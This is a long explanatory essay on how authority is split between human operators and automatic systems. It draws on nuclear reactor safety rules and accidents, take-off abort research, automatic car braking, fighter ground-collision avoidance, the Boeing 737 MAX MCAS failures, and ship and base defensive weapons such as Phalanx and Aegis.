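The draft became the American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-58.8. Its 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set minimum times that a plant's design had to provide before its safety analysis could rely on an operator's action. The NRC's staff proposed to close B-17 by endorsing this edition.

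The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel that reviews the NRC's safety work, opposed the plan in *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164* (1995). ACRS found "no technical basis" for the minimum times, and simulator exercises had not shown them to be suitably cautious. Some of the underlying data was also proprietary, so outsiders could not check it. The lack of a technical basis is a stronger objection here than it would be to the British 30-minute rule, because ANS had described its times as falling within the range of "empirically valid response times", while ONR presents the British rule as a design convention.

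In 2000 the staff instead proposed closing the issue with no new requirement, because they believed reforms since the Three Mile Island accident had dealt with it. Every plant now had its own simulator, and training was based on an analysis of each task. New emergency procedures let operators respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the fault. Each plant had also searched for its own weak points. Cost mattered too, since an earlier study had found that automating the switchover at existing plants wasn't worth the money. The committee agreed in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000).

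The transcript of the committee's meeting, ACRS (2000), records some unease about the human part of the argument. Jay Persensky of the NRC's staff argued that licensing examinations provide an indirect test, because operators who can't complete a task in time on the simulator fail, and the plant has to change something. Graham Wallis, a committee member, replied that the real question was whether operators would do it. Persensky referred him to the separate field of human reliability analysis. An examination shows that operators can perform a task when they expect trouble, which is weaker evidence than a failure rate from real emergencies.

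With the closure, the NRC chose not to require more automation than plants already had, but it did not let them replace automatic protection with people. In its 1997 notice, it had repeated its guidance that operator action can't substitute for the automatic protection of safety limits.

The 2019 edition of ANS's standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, covers methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time requirements of manual actions. Unlike the 1994 edition, its statement of scope doesn't mention minimum response times or the choice between manual and automatic action. The emphasis seems to have moved from setting general minimums for designers towards showing that the staff of a particular plant can meet its deadlines, and keep meeting them as the plant changes.

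### Four accidents

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a handful of famous accidents, because the sample excludes the thousands of times the equipment and operators did their jobs. But accidents can reveal kinds of failure that an estimate has left out.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the reactor tripped automatically within seconds of losing its normal supply of feedwater. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes. Less than three minutes later, operators stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other, because a gauge reading led them to think the cooling circuit was becoming too full. They didn't close off the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission concluded later that year that the accident would have been a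 relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The B-17 estimate covers operators who fail to take an action the plant needs. At Three Mile Island, operators instead undid something a machine had done correctly. Starting more equipment automatically wouldn't have helped, though a rule against cancelling automatic starts might have. The commission also blamed inadequate training, confusing procedures and a poor control room. Operators believed the relief valve had closed because of an indicator light, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Part of what an analyst would record as human error was therefore a design fault.

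Before a test on 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, disconnected the emergency cooling system and blocked several automatic trip signals. A system's failure rate per demand is irrelevant if someone has switched it off. But the disabled protection only partly explains the accident. In 1992 the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group revised its account in a report known as INSAG-7, which put much more weight on the reactor's design. The group found that disconnecting the emergency cooling had not affected the outcome, and that operating rules allowed some of the trip signals to be blocked.

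When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods began to enter the core from above. Their graphite sections pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and because water absorbs neutrons, this briefly increased the power there. INSAG-7 concluded that the shutdown itself may have been the decisive final contribution to the surge that destroyed the reactor. Automatic trips are usually justified on the assumption that tripping a reactor makes it safer, which was false for this design in the state the operators had brought it to.

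The automatic system was at fault at Forsmark 1 in Sweden. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit outside the plant sent a voltage surge through its electrical systems. The reactor shut down, but the surge also knocked out two of the four battery-backed power supplies. The two diesel generators that depended on them started but couldn't connect to the plant because their control equipment had lost power. Operators, who had lost some of their displays, connected these two generators by hand after about 22 minutes. Swedish regulators treated the event as serious even though the other two power trains provided enough cooling.

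Like protection channels, the four supplies were vulnerable to a shared cause. They had the same design and one surge reached all of them, so the other two could also have failed. The operators made their repair within the first half-hour, when a British safety analysis would normally not count on them to act.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, and the diesel generators started. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later and flooded most of the electrical equipment. After that, workers largely had to improvise the cooling. They powered instruments with car batteries and pumped seawater into the reactors with fire engines, but too late to prevent three meltdowns.

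The investigation committee appointed by the Japanese government found that both people and machines failed at Fukushima Daiichi. Unit 1 had a cooling system that could work without pumps. When the flood cut the system's control power, its fail-safe logic signalled the valves to close, as it would if a pipe had broken, and this blocked the cooling the reactor needed. Managers believed for hours that the system was still working. At Unit 3, operators shut down a working cooling pump before securing a replacement, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours.

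### Which actions to leave to people

In three of these accidents the automatic shutdown worked within seconds, before anyone could have diagnosed the fault. That supports automating actions that a plant needs early and that engineers can specify in advance, provided they have checked that each action is safe in every state the plant might be in. This is better evidence than the B-17 failure rates because it doesn't depend on knowing exactly how reliable operators are.

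At the 2000 meeting, John Sieber, another member of the ACRS, argued against automating the backups as well, and then the backups to those. He said the logic would become very complex, and somebody knowledgeable would still have to be present in case a backup interfered with the main recovery. Unit 1's valves are a small example of what he feared, because they followed a sensible rule in a situation it was not written for.

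The main reason to leave unforeseen events to people is that no one can program a response to them beforehand. People don't handle these events reliably, as the mistakes at Fukushima Daiichi show. How well they do depends partly on which equipment and power supplies still work. At Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres to the south, the same tsunami disabled the systems that removed heat from three of the four reactors. But one outside power line survived, so the operators could still read their instruments and keep water in the reactors. Workers laid about nine kilometres of temporary cable, mostly by hand, and began restoring the lost cooling on 14 March, before any fuel melted.

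## When a machine should overrule a pilot or driver

Nuclear engineers let operators start a safety action but try to prevent them from cancelling one. Aviation has traditionally given people more authority. The American researchers Charles Billings and David Woods developed the principle of human-centred automation in the late 1980s and 1990s. Under this principle, a pilot may hand almost any task to a machine but must keep final authority over it.

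One argument for the principle is that if people hold the pilot responsible for a crash, the pilot needs the power to prevent it. The other is that a computer may be working from bad data, and the pilot may know better.

Airline pilots keep the final say even in emergencies. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the collision avoidance system TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft, picks a manoeuvre and coordinates it with the other aircraft's TCAS. It announces "climb" or "descend" about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilots should respond within five seconds. TCAS can't fly the manoeuvre itself, and pilots may disregard its instructions.

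On 1 July 2002 two aircraft equipped with TCAS, a collision avoidance system, collided over southern Germany, killing 71 people. One crew followed its TCAS advisory to descend. The other crew received an advisory to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. If TCAS had carried out both advisories automatically, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. But TCAS also issues some unnecessary advisories, and an automatic version would carry those out too.

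Inagaki calls human-centred automation reasonable but doubts that it should apply on every occasion. He cites William Rouse's 1988 argument that people most need a machine's help when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Anyone with time to instruct and monitor the machine could probably have managed without it. Inagaki also thinks that who should have authority depends on the kind of transport. Airline pilots are well trained and have 20 to 30 seconds to respond to a ground proximity warning, while a driver may have little training and only a few seconds. He concludes that general principles can't settle the question, which needs mathematical models, simulations and experiments.

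### Aborting a take-off

Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during the take-off run. The crew must either stop on the remaining runway or take off on the remaining engine power. The standard rule is to abort below a speed called V1, which the crew calculates before each flight, and to continue above it. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin stopping and still have enough runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue, and reach a height of 35 feet by the end of the runway.

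Near V1, pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. Inagaki gives statistics on aborted take-offs in a paper for Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1998). Pilots abort about one take-off in 3,000, and about one abort in 1,000 ends with the aircraft running off the runway, which makes about one overrun in three million take-offs. In 58 percent of these overruns, the pilots began to abort above V1, when the rule is to continue. Crews could have avoided about 80 percent of the accidents by continuing or by braking correctly.

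Inagaki's model compares the expected loss when a computer decides with the expected loss when a pilot does. The engine alert may be false. The pilot may believe a false alert, dismiss a true one, or hesitate, unsure which it is. The model gives a hesitating pilot one of two policies. A trustful pilot assumes the engine has failed, and a distrustful pilot assumes it is working. Mistakes can lead to a needless abort, an overrun, or a take-off followed by an emergency landing, and the loss from each varies with the situation.

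The results depend on how fast the aircraft is going when the alert sounds:

| Speed at the alert | Who can start stopping by V1 | Whose decision has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot, even after some delay, and the computer | The pilot's |
| Below V1 but near it | The computer, and a pilot who doesn't hesitate | It depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Only the computer | It depends on the situation |
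| Even closer to V1 | Neither | The computer's |

Where the table lists the pilot or the computer as the better choice, the other can at best match its result. Far below V1, the pilot has time to recognise some false alerts, which is probably why a person does better there despite occasional mistakes. Inagaki concludes that designers should let authority pass between the pilot and the computer as the situation changes, rather than always giving the decision to one of them.

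The third row doesn't fit the speed argument well. Only the computer can react in time, but that doesn't mean it should decide. If the alert is likely to be false, a fast abort may be worse than no abort. In later summaries, Inagaki states this more loosely and gives the computer authority whenever the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate.

In the last row, where the computer has authority, neither it nor the pilot can start stopping the aircraft by V1. The computer does better because it correctly continues the take-off, while a pilot who knows the engine failed before V1 may still try to stop. The computer never aborts a take-off here, and Inagaki thinks no pilot would accept a machine that braked while the pilot was trying to fly.

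In the model, distrusting the alert does at least as well as trusting it at every speed, so a pilot who can't decide whether the engine has failed should generally keep going. This result depends on the model's assumptions. The model leaves out other reasons to abort, such as a fire or a bird strike, which can produce similar symptoms.

### Whether a better display is enough

If pilots make mistakes because they misread the situation, a designer could try to fix the display before taking away their authority. The usual alert is "engine failure", which means "abort" below V1 and "continue" above it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki suggests displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In his model, this display makes the pilot as good as the computer when it is too late for either to stop by V1. When only the computer can still stop in time, the better display doesn't resolve whether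 the pilot or the computer should decide.

*Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which new messages such as "Abort" worked better than an "engine failure" caution. It also describes a weakness it calls time-fragility. An "Abort" message may be correct when it appears and wrong a second later, which could damage pilots' trust in the display or in themselves.

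In a related experiment, the same researchers built a simulator of a two-engine aircraft and varied the display, the speed at the alert and who had authority. In one mode the pilot always decided, while in the other the computer could take over and continue the take-off when it judged that the pilot couldn't begin stopping before V1. Inagaki reports that the "Go" and "Abort" messages improved decisions, but some overruns still happened when pilots had full authority, and none happened when the computer could take over.

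The improved display wasn't enough in this simulator, although the model's results had suggested it would be enough at the very last moment. Real pilots can read "Go" correctly but have already begun to brake. The experiment is weaker evidence about real runways, where overruns are so rare that even a perfect simulator record is little evidence of how often they happen. A machine that holds the throttles forward would also introduce its own failures.

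Another experiment, by Inagaki, Moray and Itoh, tested the same idea in a simulated central heating plant. Thirty students controlled the temperature and dealt with leaking or broken pipes, helped by warnings that were correct 100, 90 or 70 percent of the time. In one mode only the student could act, while in the other the computer could also send a repair crew or shut the plant down. There were far more accidents when only the students could act. But Inagaki concluded from the results for false shutdowns that people should stay in control to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. People lost less fluid than the computer when the faults were small, particularly if the warnings were reliable, but the computer did better with severe faults.

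The plant also led the researchers to propose a level 6.5 on the scale of automation. At this level, the computer announces an action to avoid surprising people, then carries it out without allowing a veto.

### How likely the danger has to be

A much simpler calculation captures part of Inagaki's reasoning. It starts from the same threshold as the speed argument. With *p* for the probability that the danger is real, *L*_false for the loss from a wrong action and *L*_miss for the loss from a missed danger, acting beats holding back when

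*p* > *L*_false / (*L*_false + *L*_miss).

If missing a real danger is 1,000 times worse than intervening wrongly, the machine should intervene when the probability of danger is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent, compared with 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad.

An alert from a good sensor can easily fall between these two thresholds. Suppose a sensor detects 99 percent of real dangers and gives a false alert in only one of every 10,000 safe cases, but the danger arises once in 100,000 cases. Ten million cases would then include 100 real dangers, which produce 99 alerts, and nearly ten million safe cases, which produce about 1,000 alerts, so only about 9 percent of the alerts would be real. A machine with the 0.1 percent threshold would intervene on such an alert, but one with the 50 percent threshold would not.

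This calculation compares acting with doing nothing. To decide who should have authority, we have to compare a machine that acts on every alert with a person who checks first. Let *m* be the probability that the person misses a real danger or responds too late, and *f* the probability that the person acts on a false alert. The machine has the lower expected loss when

*p* × *m* × *L*_miss > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *L*_false.

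The left side is the harm that the machine prevents by not waiting for the person. The right side is the harm that the person prevents by rejecting false alerts. The table shows how likely the danger must be before the machine should act alone, assuming that the person acts on 20 percent of false alerts:

| Loss from a missed danger | Nobody can respond | The person fails half the time | The person fails 1 time in 50 |
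|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the loss from a wrong action | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 10 times | 9% | 14% | 80% |
| Equal | 50% | 62% | 98% |

In the middle row, when an alert is real half the time, the machine should act if the person has so little time that they fail half the time, but should leave the response to the person if they nearly always succeed. This roughly matches the pattern of Inagaki's result. In the top row, the machine should act on the same alert however good the person is. In the bottom row, it should act only if the danger is more likely than not, even when nobody else can respond.

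The formula simplifies Inagaki's model, in which the losses change during the take-off run. A needless abort at low speed causes a delay, while one above V1 can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Inagaki also models hesitation separately from error.

### Warning a driver or braking for them

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) applies similar reasoning to cars. In its first case, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver doesn't respond. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes.

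A warning prevents an accident only if the computer recognises the danger and detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then responds. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises 95 percent of dangers and correctly detects an inactive driver 99 percent of the time, and that 70 percent of drivers respond properly to a warning. If the brakes always work and the car can stop in time, automatic braking would prevent 94 percent of accidents and a warning only 66 percent.

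Automatic braking and driver warnings produce false alarms equally often, because both depend on the same sensors and decision rule. A false warning is annoying, but braking hard on a clear road may cause a rear-end collision.

The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. Waiting makes warnings less useful, because the driver has less time to respond, but automatic braking can wait much longer. Because the machine reacts faster than a person, it can decide later, on better evidence, after giving the person a chance to act. This is a better argument for machine authority than reaction time alone, but it applies only if the machine actually waits.

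Another drawback of warnings is that people come to depend on them. In an experiment Inagaki describes, 20 students used a cruise control system that alerted them when the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. After seven trials with correct alerts, the system failed to give one, and the students responded significantly later than they had with the alert.

Inagaki and Sheridan's other case is a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer could lock out the steering input, which they call hard protection, or stiffen the wheel but still let a determined driver turn it, which they call soft protection. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also blocks some safe lane changes, because the computer has to infer what the driver intends and drivers disagree about what counts as safe.

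In driving simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept a system that prevented them from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine take an action they have failed to take, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might accept both systems less readily on real roads.

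The law can also prevent a machine from overruling a driver. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that a rule requiring people always to be in control would not permit automatic braking. A 2016 amendment allowed systems that meet international vehicle regulations or that the driver can override or switch off.

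### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious from hard turns. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. In 2014, the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

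The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is close and the pilot hasn't begun to recover, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, don't interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted their normal low flying. Air Combat Command explains the second requirement as meaning that the system should activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system.

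Air Force Magazine describes the first save by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second". Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled up. He could not have responded to a warning, and a rule that a person must approve each recovery would have killed him.

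The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*, perhaps just because someone updated that count later. These are good results, but they don't give a success rate because they leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and pull-ups that weren't needed. The laboratory also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions, which is a claim about its capability rather than a record of its performance.

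The task also suits a machine unusually well. The ground doesn't move, and a fighter pilot almost never has a good reason to fly into it. A needless pull-up may spoil an attack or surprise another pilot in the formation, but it usually does far less harm than a crash. The threshold for intervening could therefore be a small probability of collision, but the system waits until the probability is high.

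### Automatic emergency braking

There is much more data on automatic emergency braking. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government, matched cars from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic braking had 49 percent fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle. The reduction rose from 46 percent in 2015–2017 models to 52 percent in 2021–2023 models.

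The systems are much less effective at protecting people outside cars. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports a 9 percent reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others not in motor vehicles. A person stepping into the road at night is harder to detect than the back of a car and gives the system less time to respond.

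This evidence is observational, so differences between the cars or their drivers may explain some of the reduction. The systems also commonly warn the driver before they brake, so it is hard to separate the effects of the warning and the braking. Still, a reduction of about half across millions of crashes is far stronger evidence than a simulator could provide.

American law requires cars to let the driver brake first. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the infrastructure act of 2021 calls for systems that warn of an imminent collision and then brake if the driver fails to. In May 2024 NHTSA issued a rule making these systems compulsory on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians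 in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule for light vehicles. In November 2024, the agency made minor changes and denied their other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). An industry group sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

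On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The proposed rule has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts it, although the agency's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final.

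NHTSA says it extended the deadline because the technology has progressed less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and says that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. Both accounts of the technology can be right, since many of those cars may not yet meet the tougher standard.

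False braking is a problem, though the crash figures suggest that the benefits for cars greatly outweigh it. The evidence is less reassuring for heavy trucks, which the car rule doesn't cover. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that truckers have complained of braking triggered by guardrails and overpass shadows. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

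### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor had caused a flight control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added MCAS so that the controls would feel right to pilots and meet certification rules. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Concern that pilots would be too slow to recover from a stall had little to do with Boeing's decision to add it.

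The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. When the pilots corrected this with the electric trim switches on their control columns, MCAS stopped, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still high. This happened more than 20 times before the crash. Pulling back on the column, which had interrupted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

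The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut off the electric motor moving the stabiliser. A different Lion Air crew had used them to save the same aircraft the day before. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor had also set off several other warnings, including one for a stall. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the first accident and used the switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

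Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in the aircraft's own automation and start correcting it within about four seconds. In a simulator session during development, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 investigation by a US House committee. By contrast, a British nuclear regulator would normally refuse to count on an operator for the first half-hour after a fault.

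### What the successful designs did differently

It is tempting to blame the single sensor for the 737 MAX crashes, and it was a serious mistake. But some cars brake automatically on the evidence of a single camera. The strength of evidence a machine needs depends on the harm it could do, and that is where MCAS differs most from the other two systems:

| | Auto GCAS | Automatic emergency braking | MCAS as first designed |
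|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for the person to act first | Yes, until the last moment | Usually, after a warning | No |
| Duration of the action | A few seconds | Until the car stops or the danger passes | Repeated as long as the reading stayed high |
| If the machine does nothing in a real danger | The aircraft probably crashes | The car may crash | The controls feel lighter than they should |
| If the machine acts by mistake | A needless climb | A sudden stop | The aircraft may dive into the ground |

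Failing to act is far worse than acting wrongly for Auto GCAS, but the reverse was true for MCAS. Suppose a wrong series of MCAS activations was 1,000 times worse than failing to activate when needed. MCAS should then have acted only when the probability of a real need was above 99.9 percent, and one unchecked sensor can't provide that certainty. The limit on how long an action lasts also matters, because an aircraft can recover much more easily from one mistaken nose-down push than from twenty.

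An override protects people less than it seems to. Both crews had one, but it failed to save them because they had to diagnose the fault while the machine was making their situation worse. An override works better if the person can use it without first diagnosing the fault, as when a driver turns a stiff steering wheel a little harder.

The Federal Aviation Administration allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Requiring two sensors to agree makes MCAS more likely to fail to act when it is needed, but this is a sensible trade because the aircraft can finish a flight without it.

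## How automatic defensive weapons work and how much time they have

The redesigned MCAS does not activate when its two sensors disagree, because an aircraft can finish its flight without it. A warship's crew, however, can't safely do nothing when a missile may be approaching. On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with three Soviet-designed missiles. Until then, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, navies had prepared to shoot down piloted aircraft, and their ships had no defence against small, fast, low-flying missiles.

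One American response was Phalanx, a gun with its own radars that entered service in 1980. It is a close-in weapon system, a ship's last defence against missiles that get past its longer-range weapons.

### From detection to the next target

Phalanx's search radar turns 90 times a minute. It detects an incoming missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres), and the computer starts a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and heading. The computer then classifies the object by checking whether it is coming closer, whether it can hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a preset minimum and maximum. If several objects meet all three criteria, the computer ranks up to six of them and assigns the gun to the most urgent.

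A second radar locks on to the target at about 5 nautical miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2, shooting up to 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the bullets and the missile, so the computer can measure the miss and correct the aim during the burst. The computer counts the target as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as its airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next target. The U.S. Navy calls Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon that can do all this by itself, although the Dutch Goalkeeper gun also works from search to destruction without an operator.

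None of the three checks establishes what the object is, so a friendly aircraft flying fast and straight at the ship could pass them all. Many military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio signal, but Phalanx doesn't use IFF. Using it would help only partly. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, points out that IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile.

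### What the crew decides beforehand

The crew can run Phalanx in manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, it identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, it fires without approval. An operator can also adjust the speed limits, and mechanical and software stops prevent the gun from firing into the ship's own structure.

The choice of mode can matter more than anything the crew does later. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby mode and never fired.

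The larger Aegis system can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) explains that the crew prepares Aegis with if-then rules called doctrine statements, which can refer to an object's range, bearing, height, course, speed and IFF reply. A rule might allow the system to engage anything that approaches low and fast from a certain direction without a friendly reply. The crew writes the rules for the threats it expects in a region and should update them when the ship moves to another.

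A doctrine statement does the same job as a reactor setpoint, but it is harder to get right. Engineers can calculate how fast the pressure falls after a pipe breaks, while a ship's crew has to guess what an enemy will fire and which harmless aircraft will be nearby.

According to SIPRI, the fully automatic mode of Aegis is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Montgomery reports that in normal use a person must approve each engagement, and that a switch with a physical key can disable the missile launchers. This is the Navy's own practice, since Pentagon policy has no general requirement for a human in the loop (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). According to Navy training slides posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, the commander decides whether to use automatic engagement. Even when it is selected, someone may have to take a further step before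 any weapon can fire.

Montgomery asked Aegis operators why they keep the approval step, and they gave two reasons, neither related to how much time there is. They said that a decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer, and that they didn't trust the system enough. Some of the distrust came from not understanding how the doctrine statements interact. The radar can also show false contacts, or miss real ones, in turbulent air or near a coast.

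A supervisor can still stop a weapon that is running in automatic mode. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a think-tank report, emphasises that people supervise these defensive weapons from the same ship, base or vehicle, so they can physically disable a weapon even if its software fails. But a Phalanx can fire as many as 150 rounds in the two seconds a person might take to stop it, so the supervisor is more likely to prevent the next mistaken engagement than the current one.

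### How much time a missile leaves

A missile flying just above the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. For a radar at height *h*₁ and a missile at height *h*₂, both in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres at which the radar can detect the missile is about

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

The factor of 4.12 allows for the atmosphere bending radar waves slightly around the Earth. With a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, *d* is about 28 kilometres. The table shows how long the missile would take to reach the ship from that distance and from NavWeaps's distances for Phalanx, at one speed just below that of sound and another well above it.

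| Event | Distance from ship | At 300 m/s | At 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crosses the radar horizon | 28 km | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Phalanx starts a track | 18.5 km | 62 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Second radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Missile enters the gun's effective range | 1.5 km | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

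The effective range comes from NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. The gun's bullets would take about 1.6 seconds to travel 1.5 kilometres, and a missile flying at 900 metres per second covers nearly the same distance in that time. To hit the missile at 1.5 kilometres, the gun must therefore fire when the missile is about 3 kilometres away.

If a person has to approve the shot, they have from the start of the track until the gun must open fire, which is about 49 seconds for the slower missile and 16 for the faster one. If the crew waits until the second radar has locked on, it has only 19 and 6 seconds respectively. Rough seas or a coastline behind the missile can delay detection and leave even less time.

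People can press a button about a quarter of a second after an expected light comes on, but working out what a radar track represents takes much longer. In the American reactor simulator experiments, an estimated 5 percent of groups would have needed more than 22 seconds even for the fault that operators handled fastest. Handling a reactor fault is a different task, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 16 seconds is too short for reliable approval. A crew that expects an attack might well manage in 49 seconds.

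Montgomery argues that relying on a person as the final safeguard becomes more dangerous as supersonic missiles spread. The calculation supports this argument for fast missiles, but it doesn't show that a crew needs automatic mode against a single slow missile that its radar detects early. Britain's Rapier missile system took 6 seconds from detection to launch, according to SIPRI, so a firing decision need not take much of the 49 seconds.

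### Rockets, mortar rounds and tanks

The US Army adapted Phalanx into a system called C-RAM to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. C-RAM tracks each incoming round and automatically marks off a no-fire sector around any friendly aircraft. CNAS reports that a person still has to approve every target. One operator described the job as checking that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then pressing a button.

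A rough calculation shows why the operator can have time for this. Suppose a mortar round stays in the air for 30 seconds and the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track. To hit the round 2,000 metres away, when it is falling at 200 metres per second, the gun's bullets must reach it 10 seconds before it lands. NavWeaps gives their flight time over that distance as 3.69 seconds. That leaves the operator about 11 seconds to answer a narrow question the system has already prepared. A round fired from closer would leave less time.

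Israel's Iron Dome launches missiles at incoming rockets over a much larger area. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, mostly from physics, because an unguided rocket follows a predictable path once its motor burns out. The defenders can then ignore a rocket that will fall in an open field. Some modes require a person to approve each launch and others don't, and SIPRI expects the mode to vary with the threat and how soon it will arrive. A rocket aimed at a town next to Gaza may leave residents 15 seconds to reach shelter, while one aimed at Tel Aviv leaves about a minute and a half.

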